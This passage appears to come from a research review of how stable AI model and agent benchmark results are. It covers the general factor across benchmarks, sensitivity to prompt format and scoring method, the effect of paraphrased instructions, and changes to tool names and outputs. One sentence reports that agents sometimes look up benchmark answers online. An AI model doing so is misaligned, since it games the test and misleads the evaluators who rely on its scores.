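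Three analyses found a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used July 2026 scores for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, where a configuration is a model at one setting of reasoning effort. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) had complete scores for 19 models on five benchmarks.

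The shares they report aren't directly comparable, because a single component explains at least 1/K of the variance in K benchmarks even when the benchmarks have nothing in common. If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

Solving this for r gives a fairer comparison. Haznitrama and colleagues used a method that counts only the variation benchmarks have in common, so for them r is about equal to the share itself. The correlation also gives the chance that two randomly chosen models will swap order from one benchmark to another. If scores follow a normal distribution, this chance is arccos(r)/π, with the angle in radians.

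| Study | Share of variance | Implied correlation r | Chance that two models change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 75% | 0.75 | 23% |
| Zhu | 79.4% | 0.78 | 22% |
| Krakauer | 90% | 0.88 | 16% |

For comparison, Krakauer gives 40% to 60% as the typical share in batteries of human tests. Models differ mainly in overall ability, more so than people do, so the parallel kind of unevenness seems to dominate on these benchmarks. However, the first two studies are not fully independent, because both took their scores from the same testing firm, Artificial Analysis.

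Even so, a chance of 22% means that more than one pair in five changes places, mostly pairs of models with similar scores. With a correlation of 0.78, a model that leads another by two standard deviations on one benchmark has about a 4% chance of trailing it on a second. The chance is 19% for a lead of one standard deviation and 43% for a lead of a fifth of a standard deviation. Some of these reversals come from chance variation between runs, especially when the scores are close. Whatever the cause, a general score reliably separates strong models from weak ones but gives a buyer little help in choosing among the top few.

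### Old models and new ones

The general factor partly reflects progress over time. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so scores on different tasks correlate strongly on a leaderboard that includes both old and new models. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor (R² = 0.505). Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, similarly found that the dominant factor in an older leaderboard of open models appeared to be a proxy for model size.

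Buyers mostly choose among models available at the same time, which are more alike than the full range on a leaderboard. So although it doesn't matter to buyers why one model is better than another, the relevant figure for them is how strong the general factor remains after controlling for release date.

Both Krakauer and Zhu estimated this by subtracting the trend over time from each benchmark's scores and repeating the analysis. In Krakauer's data, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, which implies a correlation of 0.71 and a 25% chance that two models change places. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu's sample was too small to estimate this drop precisely, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5. Both studies still found a general factor after the correction,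 but rankings within one generation of models are probably less stable than rankings across several.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor is breaking up as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those released in the next six months, and 64% among later ones. The last drop coincides with the arrival of models trained to reason at length.

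These figures come from samples of eight, seven and four models. With four models, even four unrelated benchmarks would typically produce a first component of around 60% by chance, so the 64% isn't evidence for or against a dominant factor. Krakauer acknowledges that this sample is too small for a statistical test. Scores on some of these benchmarks were also approaching 100%, and as the real differences between models shrink, noise and small quirks account for more of the remaining variation. When Krakauer added the models one by one to a single growing sample, the first component's share stayed above 90%. Zhu's later and larger sample also has one clearly dominant factor, so the evidence for a decline is weak so far.

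Better signs of specialisation appear after the general factor is removed. In Krakauer's data, models that did better than expected on MATH, a set of competition problems, also tended to do better than expected on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions (r = 0.59). The same was true of school arithmetic and short programming exercises (r = 0.53). Most of the negative correlation between these two groups, which Krakauer emphasises, results from how the scores are calculated. If a model's five scores are measured against its own general level, some must lie below it whenever others lie above. For five equally weighted benchmarks, the average correlation has to be about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

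### How much a general score can predict

Zhu tested whether the extra detail helps in practice to predict benchmark scores. He hid one benchmark at a time and estimated each model's score on it from the other eleven, once using a simple average of the other scores and once using three separate factors. The targets were four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work: GDPval (professional assignments), Terminal-Bench, and two from the τ-Bench family, which simulates customer service.

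The simple average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The typical error fell from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. The improvement was statistically clear overall and for three of the four benchmarks, but not for τ²-Bench. The three factors did better with linear methods, which predicted best, while the simple average did better with methods based on decision trees.

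One number therefore doesn't capture all the structure, but the rest adds little to a forecast of how models compare on whole benchmarks. The remaining 19% mixes measurement noise with abilities specific to the hidden benchmark, and the only way to learn about those abilities is to test the models on that kind of work. The forecasts are also on the standardised scale, so they can indicate that a model will score half a standard deviation above the other models on a new benchmark, but not whether it will succeed at 90% of the tasks or 20%. Predicting the success rate also requires knowing how hard the new tasks are.

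The results apply only to the kinds of tasks on the leaderboard. Zhu's twelve benchmarks are all text-based, because too few models had scores on the one benchmark with images. Artificial Analysis also runs every model in the same scaffold, so the data don't include any crossing caused by different scaffolds.

### What benchmark averages hide

A benchmark score is an average, so it can hide crossing, where one agent does better on some tasks and another on others. If one agent solves the first 50 tasks of a 100-task benchmark and another solves the last 50, both score 50%. A factor analysis of such scores treats the agents as identical, though a customer who needs one of the first 50 tasks done would find only the first agent useful. Leading agents may differ much less than this, but agents with similar scores can still solve partly different sets of tasks.

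Haznitrama and colleagues looked beyond average scores with three tests that psychologists use on people, and found that changes that might seem superficial had large effects. In one test, a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can no longer contain any. The researchers gave models the full history of moves, so the models didn't need to remember it. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as an image and 0.99 when it also had a text description, although the text added no new information. The format made no significant difference for the eleven people who took the test. Their difficulty was remembering which boxes they had already opened, and they scored 0.98 when they could see the history.

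Another test, Raven's matrices, requires the player to work out the pattern in a grid and fill in the missing cell. In a text version with 200 puzzles, the models either chose among eight answers or wrote their own. Grok 4 Fast solved 69.0% of the puzzles when choosing an answer and 55.5% when writing one, while GPT-5 solved 54.0% and 60.5%. GPT-5's five-point lead on written answers could be due to chance, but the 20-point swing between formats is almost three times its standard error. Grok ran without extended reasoning on this test and GPT-5 ran with it, so the difference may come from the settings as much as from the models. All the models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may have closed these gaps.

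The same study illustrates how hard it is to show that a narrow skill is independent of general ability. Scores on the image version of Raven's matrices had almost no correlation with the models' average on standard benchmarks (r = 0.09), but with only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Combined scores on all three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the benchmark average, so models that did well on the benchmarks mostly did well here too, although their ranking could change with the format.

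## How success varies with the wording of the prompt

People describe the same job to an agent in different words. Some differences are trivial, such as capital letters, while others change how much the agent knows about the job. The first large measurements, made in 2023 on models that answered short questions, showed that even punctuation could determine whether a model succeeded. Later studies trace much of that effect to weak models and crude scoring, but some agents still fail noticeably more often when someone rewords their tasks.

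### Spaces, colons and capitals

Prompts for short questions often label their parts, for example with `Passage:` before a text and `Answer:` where the model should continue. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the form of these labels but kept their words. The two formats in each pair below differ in one kind of detail, and "…" stands for the text to be filled in.

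| What changes | First format | Accuracy | Second format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | `COMMENT: … ANSWER: …` | 61.4% | `comment: … answer: …` | 71.4% |
| Numbering | `Sentence[I]- … Sentence[II]- …` | 36.0% | `Sentence[A]- … Sentence[B]- …` | 61.4% |
| Separator | `passage:… answer:…` | 4.3% | `passage … answer …` | 82.6% |

The task in the last row is to say whether a stereotype in a short passage concerns gender, profession, race or religion. Random guessing would get about 25% right, so a score of 4.3% means the first format pushed the model towards particular wrong answers.

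Sclar and colleagues wrote a program called FormatSpread to measure such effects systematically. It builds prompt formats from a small grammar, in which each field consists of a label, a separator and a slot for text, and further rules join fields and number lists of options. The program can change the capitalization, separators, spacing and numbering style, but never the words of a label, so all the formats for a task have the same meaning. It also excludes layouts that people would be unlikely to write.

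FormatSpread draws a random sample of these formats and estimates

spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format.

Testing every format on every question would take a great many tests, so the program uses a method called Thompson sampling, which relies on the same beta distribution as the beta reputation rule. It counts each format's successes and failures. In each round it draws a random accuracy from every format's distribution, then tests the format with the highest draw on another small batch of questions. Formats that have done badly soon stop getting tests, which leaves more for those that might still be the best. Half of the tests go to this search and the other half to a similar search for the worst format. With 320 formats and 51,200 tests (an average of 160 per format), the estimate came within one percentage point of the true spread, compared with four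 points when the tests were divided equally between formats.

Sclar and colleagues tested models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random prompt formats per task, the median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Format also affected larger models. With 320 formats per task, the median spread was 17.1 points for a compressed version of LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5.

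The spread is the gap between the best and worst formats, so it grows with the number of formats tested. Testing 20 formats instead of 10 would raise it by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. The spread also exaggerates the difference a typical user would notice, because users don't deliberately choose the worst format. In a test of 500 formats on 30 tasks, the standard deviation between formats was about four points on the median task.

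A format that works well for one model may not work well for another, so evaluators can't simply pick one good format for every model. When one format beat another on one model, the same format won on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, little better than chance. In terms of the log-odds sum, there was a large interaction between model and format, and it could change which model came out ahead. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, it trailed by at least two points in another format 14% of the time.

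### Stronger models and majority votes

Newer and larger models depend much less on format. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) tested eight small open models on 52 tasks from the same collection, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of those tasks. The table gives results on the ten tasks for two of the small models and both large ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Average spread between formats |
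|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 points |

Qwen leads Llama by four points, but each model's spread is about four times as large, so an evaluator who happened to use a bad format for Qwen could easily rank the two in the wrong order. DeepSeek leads GPT-4.1 by nearly 12 points, which is more than either model's average spread, although their spreads reached 8 to 10 points on some individual tasks.

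The study's main purpose was to compare ways of making models less sensitive to prompt format. Light extra training on prompts in many formats did little. Calibration, which estimates a model's general preference for certain answers and corrects for it, worked poorly when some answers were much more common than others.

Asking the same question in several formats and taking the most common answer was more successful. This majority vote cut the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek, with no loss of accuracy. It requires one extra call to the model for each extra format, and it needs answers that a program can easily compare, such as labels or numbers. A majority vote among five different repairs to a program would be much harder.

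### How a scorer can create sensitivity

Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates for each. A template is a fixed wording with a slot for the question. The templates differed in how they phrased the instruction, whether they labelled the options with letters or numbers, and how they asked for the answer.

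A prompt template can change a model's measured accuracy just by changing how the model phrases its answer. One common scoring method checks the reply for a fixed pattern, such as an opening "B". The model may reply "B" with one template and "The second option is right" with another. Both replies are correct, but only the first gets credit.

In likelihood scoring, the researcher lists the allowed answers, looks up how probable the model considers each one as the next piece of text, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, regardless of what the model would actually write. Suppose the correct answer is B and a model is about to write "The answer is B". It might give a probability of 97% to "The" as its next word, 1% to "A" and 0.5% to "B". The scorer compares only the letters, so it records A and marks the model wrong. With a template that makes the model reply with a bare letter,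 the same model would probably get the question right.

Hua and colleagues replaced these methods with a judge, a second language model that was given the question, the correct answer and the reply, and checked whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Under the judge, its average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was about half a percentage point.

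Model rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings of the same four open models under two templates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Adding three commercial models raises the judge's correlation for GPQA Diamond from 0.50 to 0.90. The higher value is probably a poor guide to comparisons between models of similar strength, because adding clearly stronger models raises the correlation without making the original four any easier to tell apart.

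A program can also score answers accurately if its rules are good enough. For MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either scoring method.

Sclar and colleagues' own data support the criticism. Changing a single detail of a format moved accuracy by at least five points 24% of the time when they matched the start of the reply, but only 11% of the time when they scored by likelihood. In the stereotype task, which format did better depended on the scoring method. Likelihood scoring gave 4.3% for the format with colons and 82.6% for the one without, while matching the start of the reply gave 61.2% with colons and 33.2% without.

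### What better scoring leaves

For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. All 12 answers got the same verdict on 73% of the questions, ranging from 52% on GPQA Diamond to 88% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. On the other 27%, the model was right with some wordings and wrong with others. The models always picked the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain these changes, though the rounding effects that make identical runs differ may explain some.

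Rewording a prompt barely changes the average score because some wrong answers become right while some right answers become wrong. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found the same pattern in four models he trained. The interaction between the phrasing and the question accounted for 54% of the variability in results on single questions, and more than 70% on some tasks. A single template was rarely the best or worst for every question. Choosing the prompt that does best on a sample of tasks therefore does little to ensure that it will work on the one task a user needs done.

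Sadrieh's thesis also suggests why training on many phrasings doesn't fully remove a model's sensitivity to wording. During training, each phrasing of a question pushes the model's internal parameters up or down. For 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions, and averaging the pushes cancelled out about a fifth of their total. Ordinary training on several phrasings raised accuracy but didn't reliably make results on single questions more stable. Two methods that resolve the conflicts before updating the model nearly halved the variance in models where training could change every parameter, with little loss of accuracy.

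### Rewording the instructions of an agent

Results from short questions don't transfer directly to agents. An agent that misreads its instructions may spend a whole run on the wrong task, but it may also notice the mistake when a tool returns something unexpected. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

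Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code, and the agent's final answer has to match the official one. In tau-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings, and succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24.

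Each agent attempted every task five times with the original instructions, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

- **Wording.** GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- **Tool faults.** Every tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
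- **Data formats.** Times changed from the 24-hour to the 12-hour clock, for example, and fields got new names or a different layout.

For each change, they calculated a robustness score:

min(success rate after the change / original success rate, 1).

Tool faults and new data formats had little effect on most models, with scores close to 1 on tau-bench and still high on GAIA. The effects of paraphrasing the prompt varied much more. Most of the leading models coped with paraphrases on tau-bench, but several models' success rates fell substantially on GAIA. The latest models were generally a little more robust than older ones.

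The fault test was mild because the agent saw few of the faults, which were introduced into 20% of tool calls. According to Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and the retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so only about 2% of all tool calls return a fault to the agent. The researchers also note that their format changes cover only a small part of what can change around an agent in practice. Faults therefore appeared harmless and paraphrases harmful partly because the fault test was milder than the paraphrase test.

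The robustness score also can't show improvement, because it is capped at 1. An agent whose success rate rises from 50% to 60% with paraphrases gets the same score as one whose rate doesn't change. The cap makes agents look slightly more fragile than they are. If rewording has no real effect, but chance moves the ratio around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the cap lowers every ratio above 1 to 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average score is about 0.98.

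Dividing one success rate by the other also makes a weak agent look more fragile than a strong one when both fall by the same number of percentage points. A fall from 25% to 20% gives a score of 0.80, while a fall from 90% to 85% gives 0.94. In log-odds, the strong agent's fall is larger, at 0.46 compared with 0.29 for the weak one. Changes that cancel out, as they did in Hua and colleagues' data, don't affect the score. An agent that fails half the tasks it used to solve, but solves an equal number that it used to fail, would still score 1.

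Besides robustness, Rabanser and colleagues measured how consistently each agent behaved over repeated runs and how well its stated confidence predicted success. Success rates rose steadily from the oldest of these models to the newest, a span of just over two years, but a combined reliability score improved only a little. Recent models, especially Anthropic's, were better than older ones at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they weren't noticeably better at telling which tasks they would fail. So users can't count on an agent to warn them when their wording has misled it.

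### Why paraphrases hurt more on GAIA

Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to the number of actions open to the agent. On tau-bench, only a few sequences of tool calls make sense for a given request. If a customer wants to cancel a flight, almost any reading of the request leads the agent to the same booking and cancellation tool. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may search for something else, open other pages and build each later step on the first mistake.

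This is plausible, but the study didn't vary the number of available actions while holding the rest constant, and the benchmarks differ in other ways that could produce the same result. For example, if a paraphrase makes a detail unclear, the agent in tau-bench can ask its customer to clarify it, whereas the agent on GAIA has nobody to ask.

The scoring also differs. The airline database doesn't record how a request was phrased, whereas GAIA compares the agent's final answer with an official one. If a paraphrase makes the required unit or rounding less clear, an agent could find the right answer but fail for reporting it in the wrong form. Part of the loss on GAIA could therefore be the same kind of scoring problem that Hua and colleagues found in short questions.

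Agents may also score higher with the original wording because it makes the answers easier to find online. Rabanser and colleagues mention that agents sometimes look up benchmark answers, and a search for the exact text of a published question is more likely to find a page with the answer than a search for a paraphrase. In that case, the lower score after rewording would be a better measure of the agent's ability.

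Small changes to the text do not seem to be harmful in themselves. The GAIA test of new data formats also put the question in lower case, wrote out its dates in words, and added "Please" at the start and "Thank you" at the end, but most models did only slightly worse. The more harmful paraphrases restructured the sentence, so they could more easily have changed what it asked for. Giving GAIA agents a user to question, or limiting their tools, would directly test which explanation is right.

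### A second test with simple jobs

Paraphrasing the prompt can also lower success on simple tasks with few possible actions. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping, such as booking the cheapest flight between two cities. A program checks whether the calendar, booking or order is correct at the end. Gupta ran Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each in two scaffolds, ReAct and Reflexion. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its own failures.

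Each description had an original version and two altered ones. The lighter changes replaced words with synonyms, wrote dates differently and reordered the requirements. The stronger version added paraphrasing, irrelevant details and corrections in the middle of the request. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original descriptions to 88.1% with the stronger changes, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Most of the drop came with the lighter changes, so the irrelevant details and corrections were not the only cause.

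The sample is small. Gemini's percentages correspond to 155 and 141 successes, each out of 160 runs, but each set of runs covered only 20 tasks, with eight runs per task. If rewording had made two of the tasks impossible, that would explain the whole drop. Both models are also old, and success rates this close to 100% make differences between them hard to see.

Rewording seems to have acted mostly as a main effect here, lowering both models' success rates by a similar amount. For comparing agents, that similarity is more informative than the size of the drops. Gupta reports that ReAct was more robust than Reflexion, since Gemini lost 7.5 points with ReAct and 10 with Reflexion. But Reflexion started from a slightly lower success rate, and in log-odds the drops are almost the same, at about 1.5 for ReAct and 1.4 for Reflexion. These data therefore give little reason to think that either scaffold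 is more robust to rewording. Rabanser and colleagues' results on GAIA are better evidence of an interaction, because the same paraphrases hurt some models much more than others.

### Rewording and leaving information out

All of these studies aim to reword a task without changing it. A practical test is whether a careful person would accept exactly the same results as correct for both versions. "Book a flight for Friday morning" and "I need to fly on Friday AM" pass this test. "Book me a flight this week" doesn't, because several bookings would satisfy it and the customer may want only one of them.

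Automatic paraphrases can change how hard a task is. One GAIA-style example from Rabanser and colleagues asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase remarks that "the eiffel tower is in france right?" and asks about Paris, which makes the task easier because the agent no longer has to work out the country or the city. In an airline example, from a stronger level of rewording than the one used for the main results, a customer with three checked bags becomes someone with "a few bags with me", three in total. This makes the task harder, because an agent could reasonably take those for hand luggage. The robustness score counts both changes as effects of wording, and because it is capped at 1, it doesn't show any overall gain from the easier versions.

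Some reported benefits of good prompting may come from extra information in the prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues, in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, analysed 132,000 prompt variants and found that performance varied less where its average was higher. They credit technical terms from the subject and explicit instructions, both of which can make a request more specific. Part of the pattern is probably arithmetic, because scores near 100% have less room to vary. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also added missing facts to some of the OSWorld instructions they rewrote.

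The distinction matters for deciding who is responsible for a failure. A better model can learn to treat two wordings of one request alike, but no model can reliably guess a fact that it has no way of finding out. If a missing detail has m equally likely values, each requiring a different result, and the agent can't look it up or ask, then it can succeed in at most 1/m of such cases on average. (The benchmark AgentPerturb tests missing user information directly.)

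Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of clear requests. One client always writes clearly, while half of another client's requests leave out a detail that has two equally likely values. If the agent has to guess the missing detail, it will succeed on 90% of the first client's jobs and 67.5% of the second's. If two copies of the agent each worked for one of these clients, a reputation system that stores only successes and failures would show a 22.5-point gap between them.

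## How success varies with tool names, descriptions and lists

An agent reads text about its tools as well as the user's request. The makers of those tools can change that text without telling the agent's users. They might rename a function, rewrite its documentation or add a second tool that does nearly the same thing. Any of these changes may make the agent less likely to complete the same request.

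### How an agent calls a tool

The scaffold gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and a list of arguments (the values the tool needs). The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments from the request or from earlier results. The scaffold runs the tool and adds its output to the conversation, and the model uses that output to choose its next step.

*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants the exchange rate from euros to dollars on 1 January 2022. The tool list has three currency tools. One converts an amount of money, one gives the latest rate, and `currency_conversion.get_rate` gives the rate on a chosen date. The model has to pick the last of these, fill in two currencies and a date, and find the rate in the output. The table shows how changes to the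 tool interface can disrupt these steps. The last row applies a change from *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of older models.

| Change | Example | Step affected |
|---|---|---|
| New name | `currency_conversion.get_rate` becomes `fx_historical_lookup` | Picking the tool |
| Reworded description | "currency conversion rate" becomes "foreign exchange mid-market reference rate" | Picking the tool |
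| Near-duplicate | `currency_conversion.get_rate_forecast` joins the list | Picking the tool |
| New argument name | `from_currency` becomes `source_unit` | Filling in the arguments |
| New output field | `rate` becomes `Object_1` | Reading the output |

### Changes at each step

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested which steps of tool use are most fragile by changing one part of the process at a time. Seven models handled requests that each needed a single call to one of 16 simulated tools. They succeeded 97.9% of the time when nothing was changed. The table gives their average success rate after light, medium and heavy changes.

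| What changed | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | 99.5% | 91.9% | 84.1% |
| The user's request | 95.8% | 86.6% | 49.4% |
| Reports of timeouts and other faults | 95.4% | 60.3% | 50.6% |
| The tool's output | 62.0% | 52.8% | 21.6% |

Light changes to tool names and descriptions, such as a readable alias, did not measurably reduce success, but heavy ones, such as a name that looks like an internal code, reduced it by about 15 percentage points. Averaged over all three levels of change, success was 93.0% with new names, 92.7% with vaguer descriptions and about 90% when neighbouring tools became more alike.

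Changes to the output reduced success far more, but some of them removed the answer. Models succeeded in only 14.2% of the cases where the output had lost information. A person checked 60 of these cases and found that at least part of the answer was recoverable in all 20 light cases but in only 7 of the 20 heavy ones.

When ToolRobustBench renamed, reordered or regrouped the output's fields, success was still only 46.0%, although these changes shouldn't remove any information. This is hard to reconcile with the findings of Rabanser and colleagues, whose agents mostly coped with new field names and layouts. Their agents may have done better because they only had to use the output to finish a job. In ToolRobustBench the model had to return the original result, so it may have been marked wrong for repeating the new field names.

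The models also had different weaknesses. GPT-5.4 mini came third of the seven overall but last when names and descriptions changed, with 85.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came second on those changes, with 95.8%, but last when the output changed, with 31.9%. A buyer choosing between the two would need to know which kind of change to expect.

A software update often changes several things at once. Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs of changes and found that the models did worse with both changes than with the more harmful one alone. This would happen even if the two changes affected the models independently. With heavy changes, the average success rates for the two changes separately were about 29% and 72%. Independent effects would give a success rate of 21% with both, the product of those rates, and the models achieved 20%. With medium changes, the models achieved 45%, somewhat below the 55%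 that the same calculation predicts.

### Unfamiliar names

Qi and colleagues tested newer models with a harsher kind of renaming, in which a tool's new name shared no meaningful word with the old one but its description stayed accurate. They used about 1,000 requests and lists of at most ten tools, which always included the correct one. The table shows how often each model picked a wrong or nonexistent tool.

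| Model | Original | New name | Reworded description | Similar tools added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% | 10.1% | 17.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% | 14.6% | 20.3% |

The likely cause is that models tend to use particular names for tools. When Qi and colleagues hid the tool list and asked six open models ten times which tool they would call, the most common name made up 61% to 78% of the answers on average. This tendency did no harm when the listed name matched the model's usual one, and Llama 3.1 8B then picked a wrong tool about 5% of the time. When the listed name differed, it picked a wrong tool for 18% of the requests where the tendency was weakest and 79% of those where it was strongest. A model can even call a tool by its usual name when no such tool is on the list.

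Renaming the tools hurt the four newer models about equally. It lowered their log-odds of picking the right tool by 1.6 to 2.0, so GPT-6.1 Sol stayed first and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash last. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 changed places, but that could be chance, because they were only about a percentage point apart both before and after.

These error rates are probably higher than ordinary renaming would cause in a working agent. The models ran without extended reasoning and had only one attempt, whereas an agent that calls a nonexistent tool usually gets an error message and can try again. Many of the new names were also more obscure than the old ones, such as `msg_dispatch` for `send_email`. The readable aliases in ToolRobustBench did not do similar damage, which suggests that renaming matters most when the new name gives little hint of what the tool does.

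### Small models

Small models make many more of these mistakes. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on a benchmark of 105 requests, using several versions of the tool names but keeping the descriptions the same.

| Tool names | Correct tool picked |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.1% |
| A few characters added, dropped or replaced | 37.1% |
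| Reversed or random | 31.9% |
| Swapped between tools | 48.6% |
| Chosen to suit the model | 68.6% |

The model did better with misleading tool names than with slightly misspelt ones, probably because it has to copy the name exactly. If it corrects a misspelling as it copies, it calls a tool that doesn't exist.

Lee and colleagues produced the names in the last row by showing the model each tool's description and asking it 32 times what to call the tool. They used the answer with the most close variants among the others, on the theory that a model repeats names it often saw in training. The unchanged model succeeded more often with these names than with the original ones.

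Larger models gained less from this. GPT-4.1 mini improved from 79.1% to 82.9%, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 75.2% to 74.3%, but with only 105 requests, either change could be due to chance. On a separate test that required picking several tools, the method raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 72.2% to 84.3%.

Lee and colleagues tried the misspelt names only on four small models, but Qi and colleagues compared two sizes of one model, Llama 3.1, on 300 requests. With expected tool names, the 8-billion-parameter version picked a wrong tool about 5% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter version 3%. With unexpected names and reworded descriptions, the rates were 50% and 37%. The error rate rose by 34 percentage points for the larger model and 45 for the smaller one, but the increases in log-odds were nearly the same, at 3.0 and 2.9. Size seems to help mainly by making errors rarer in general,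 and much less by reducing the model's sensitivity to names.

### Near-duplicates and long lists

Adding a tool can cause errors even if the existing tools don't change. When Qi and colleagues added two or three tools with similar names but different functions, the four newer models chose the wrong tool 13.6% to 20.3% of the time. Some of the added tools might fool a person too. In the exchange-rate example, one added tool is called `conversion_rate_history`, which sounds right for a question about a past date, so a reader could rule it out only by its description.

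*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested much longer lists. Four models attempted 102 simulated jobs involving calendars, email and files, choosing from 100 tools at every step. Most of the tools were irrelevant to the job, but some were near-duplicates. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite completed every job, Nova 2 Pro Preview completed 83%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48%. When the scaffold showed only the one tool needed next, Haiku's success rate rose to 94%. The gap between Haiku and Sonnet shrank from 52 points to about six, so the length of the list affected the differences between models as well as their success rates.

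A shorter list helps only if it contains the right tool. Average success was 61% when the model was given the five tools whose text best matched the task's keywords, compared with 83% when it was given the full list. Success reached 99% when the model was given one tool per step, but this required a specification of what every tool needs and produces, and a formal statement of each job's goal. The model also had no choice of tool in this setup, so the 99% mainly shows that picking tools was the only hard part of these jobs.

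All four models are old, and Sonnet 4's perfect score suggests that a strong model can handle a list of 100 tools. The similar tools in Qi and colleagues' test seem to be a bigger problem than the length of the list. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because an agent in Babu and Iyer's test could pick a wrong tool and still finish the job.

### False and missing information

Tests with single calls and simulated tools leave out most of what a working agent does. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on long professional jobs, all in OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold. It used 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon covers work across several software applications and scores each run as pass or fail.

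Xu and colleagues altered one of four things the agent reads: the user's request, the procedures for the job, the context from earlier conversation, or the tool interface. They altered it in one of three ways, by removing needed information, adding irrelevant material or introducing an error, which makes 12 combinations. Every model attempted each task once without changes and once with each combination, for 300 altered runs per benchmark. The relative loss is the fall in score divided by the original score.

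| Model | APEX-Agents: original → altered | Loss | Toolathlon: original → altered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
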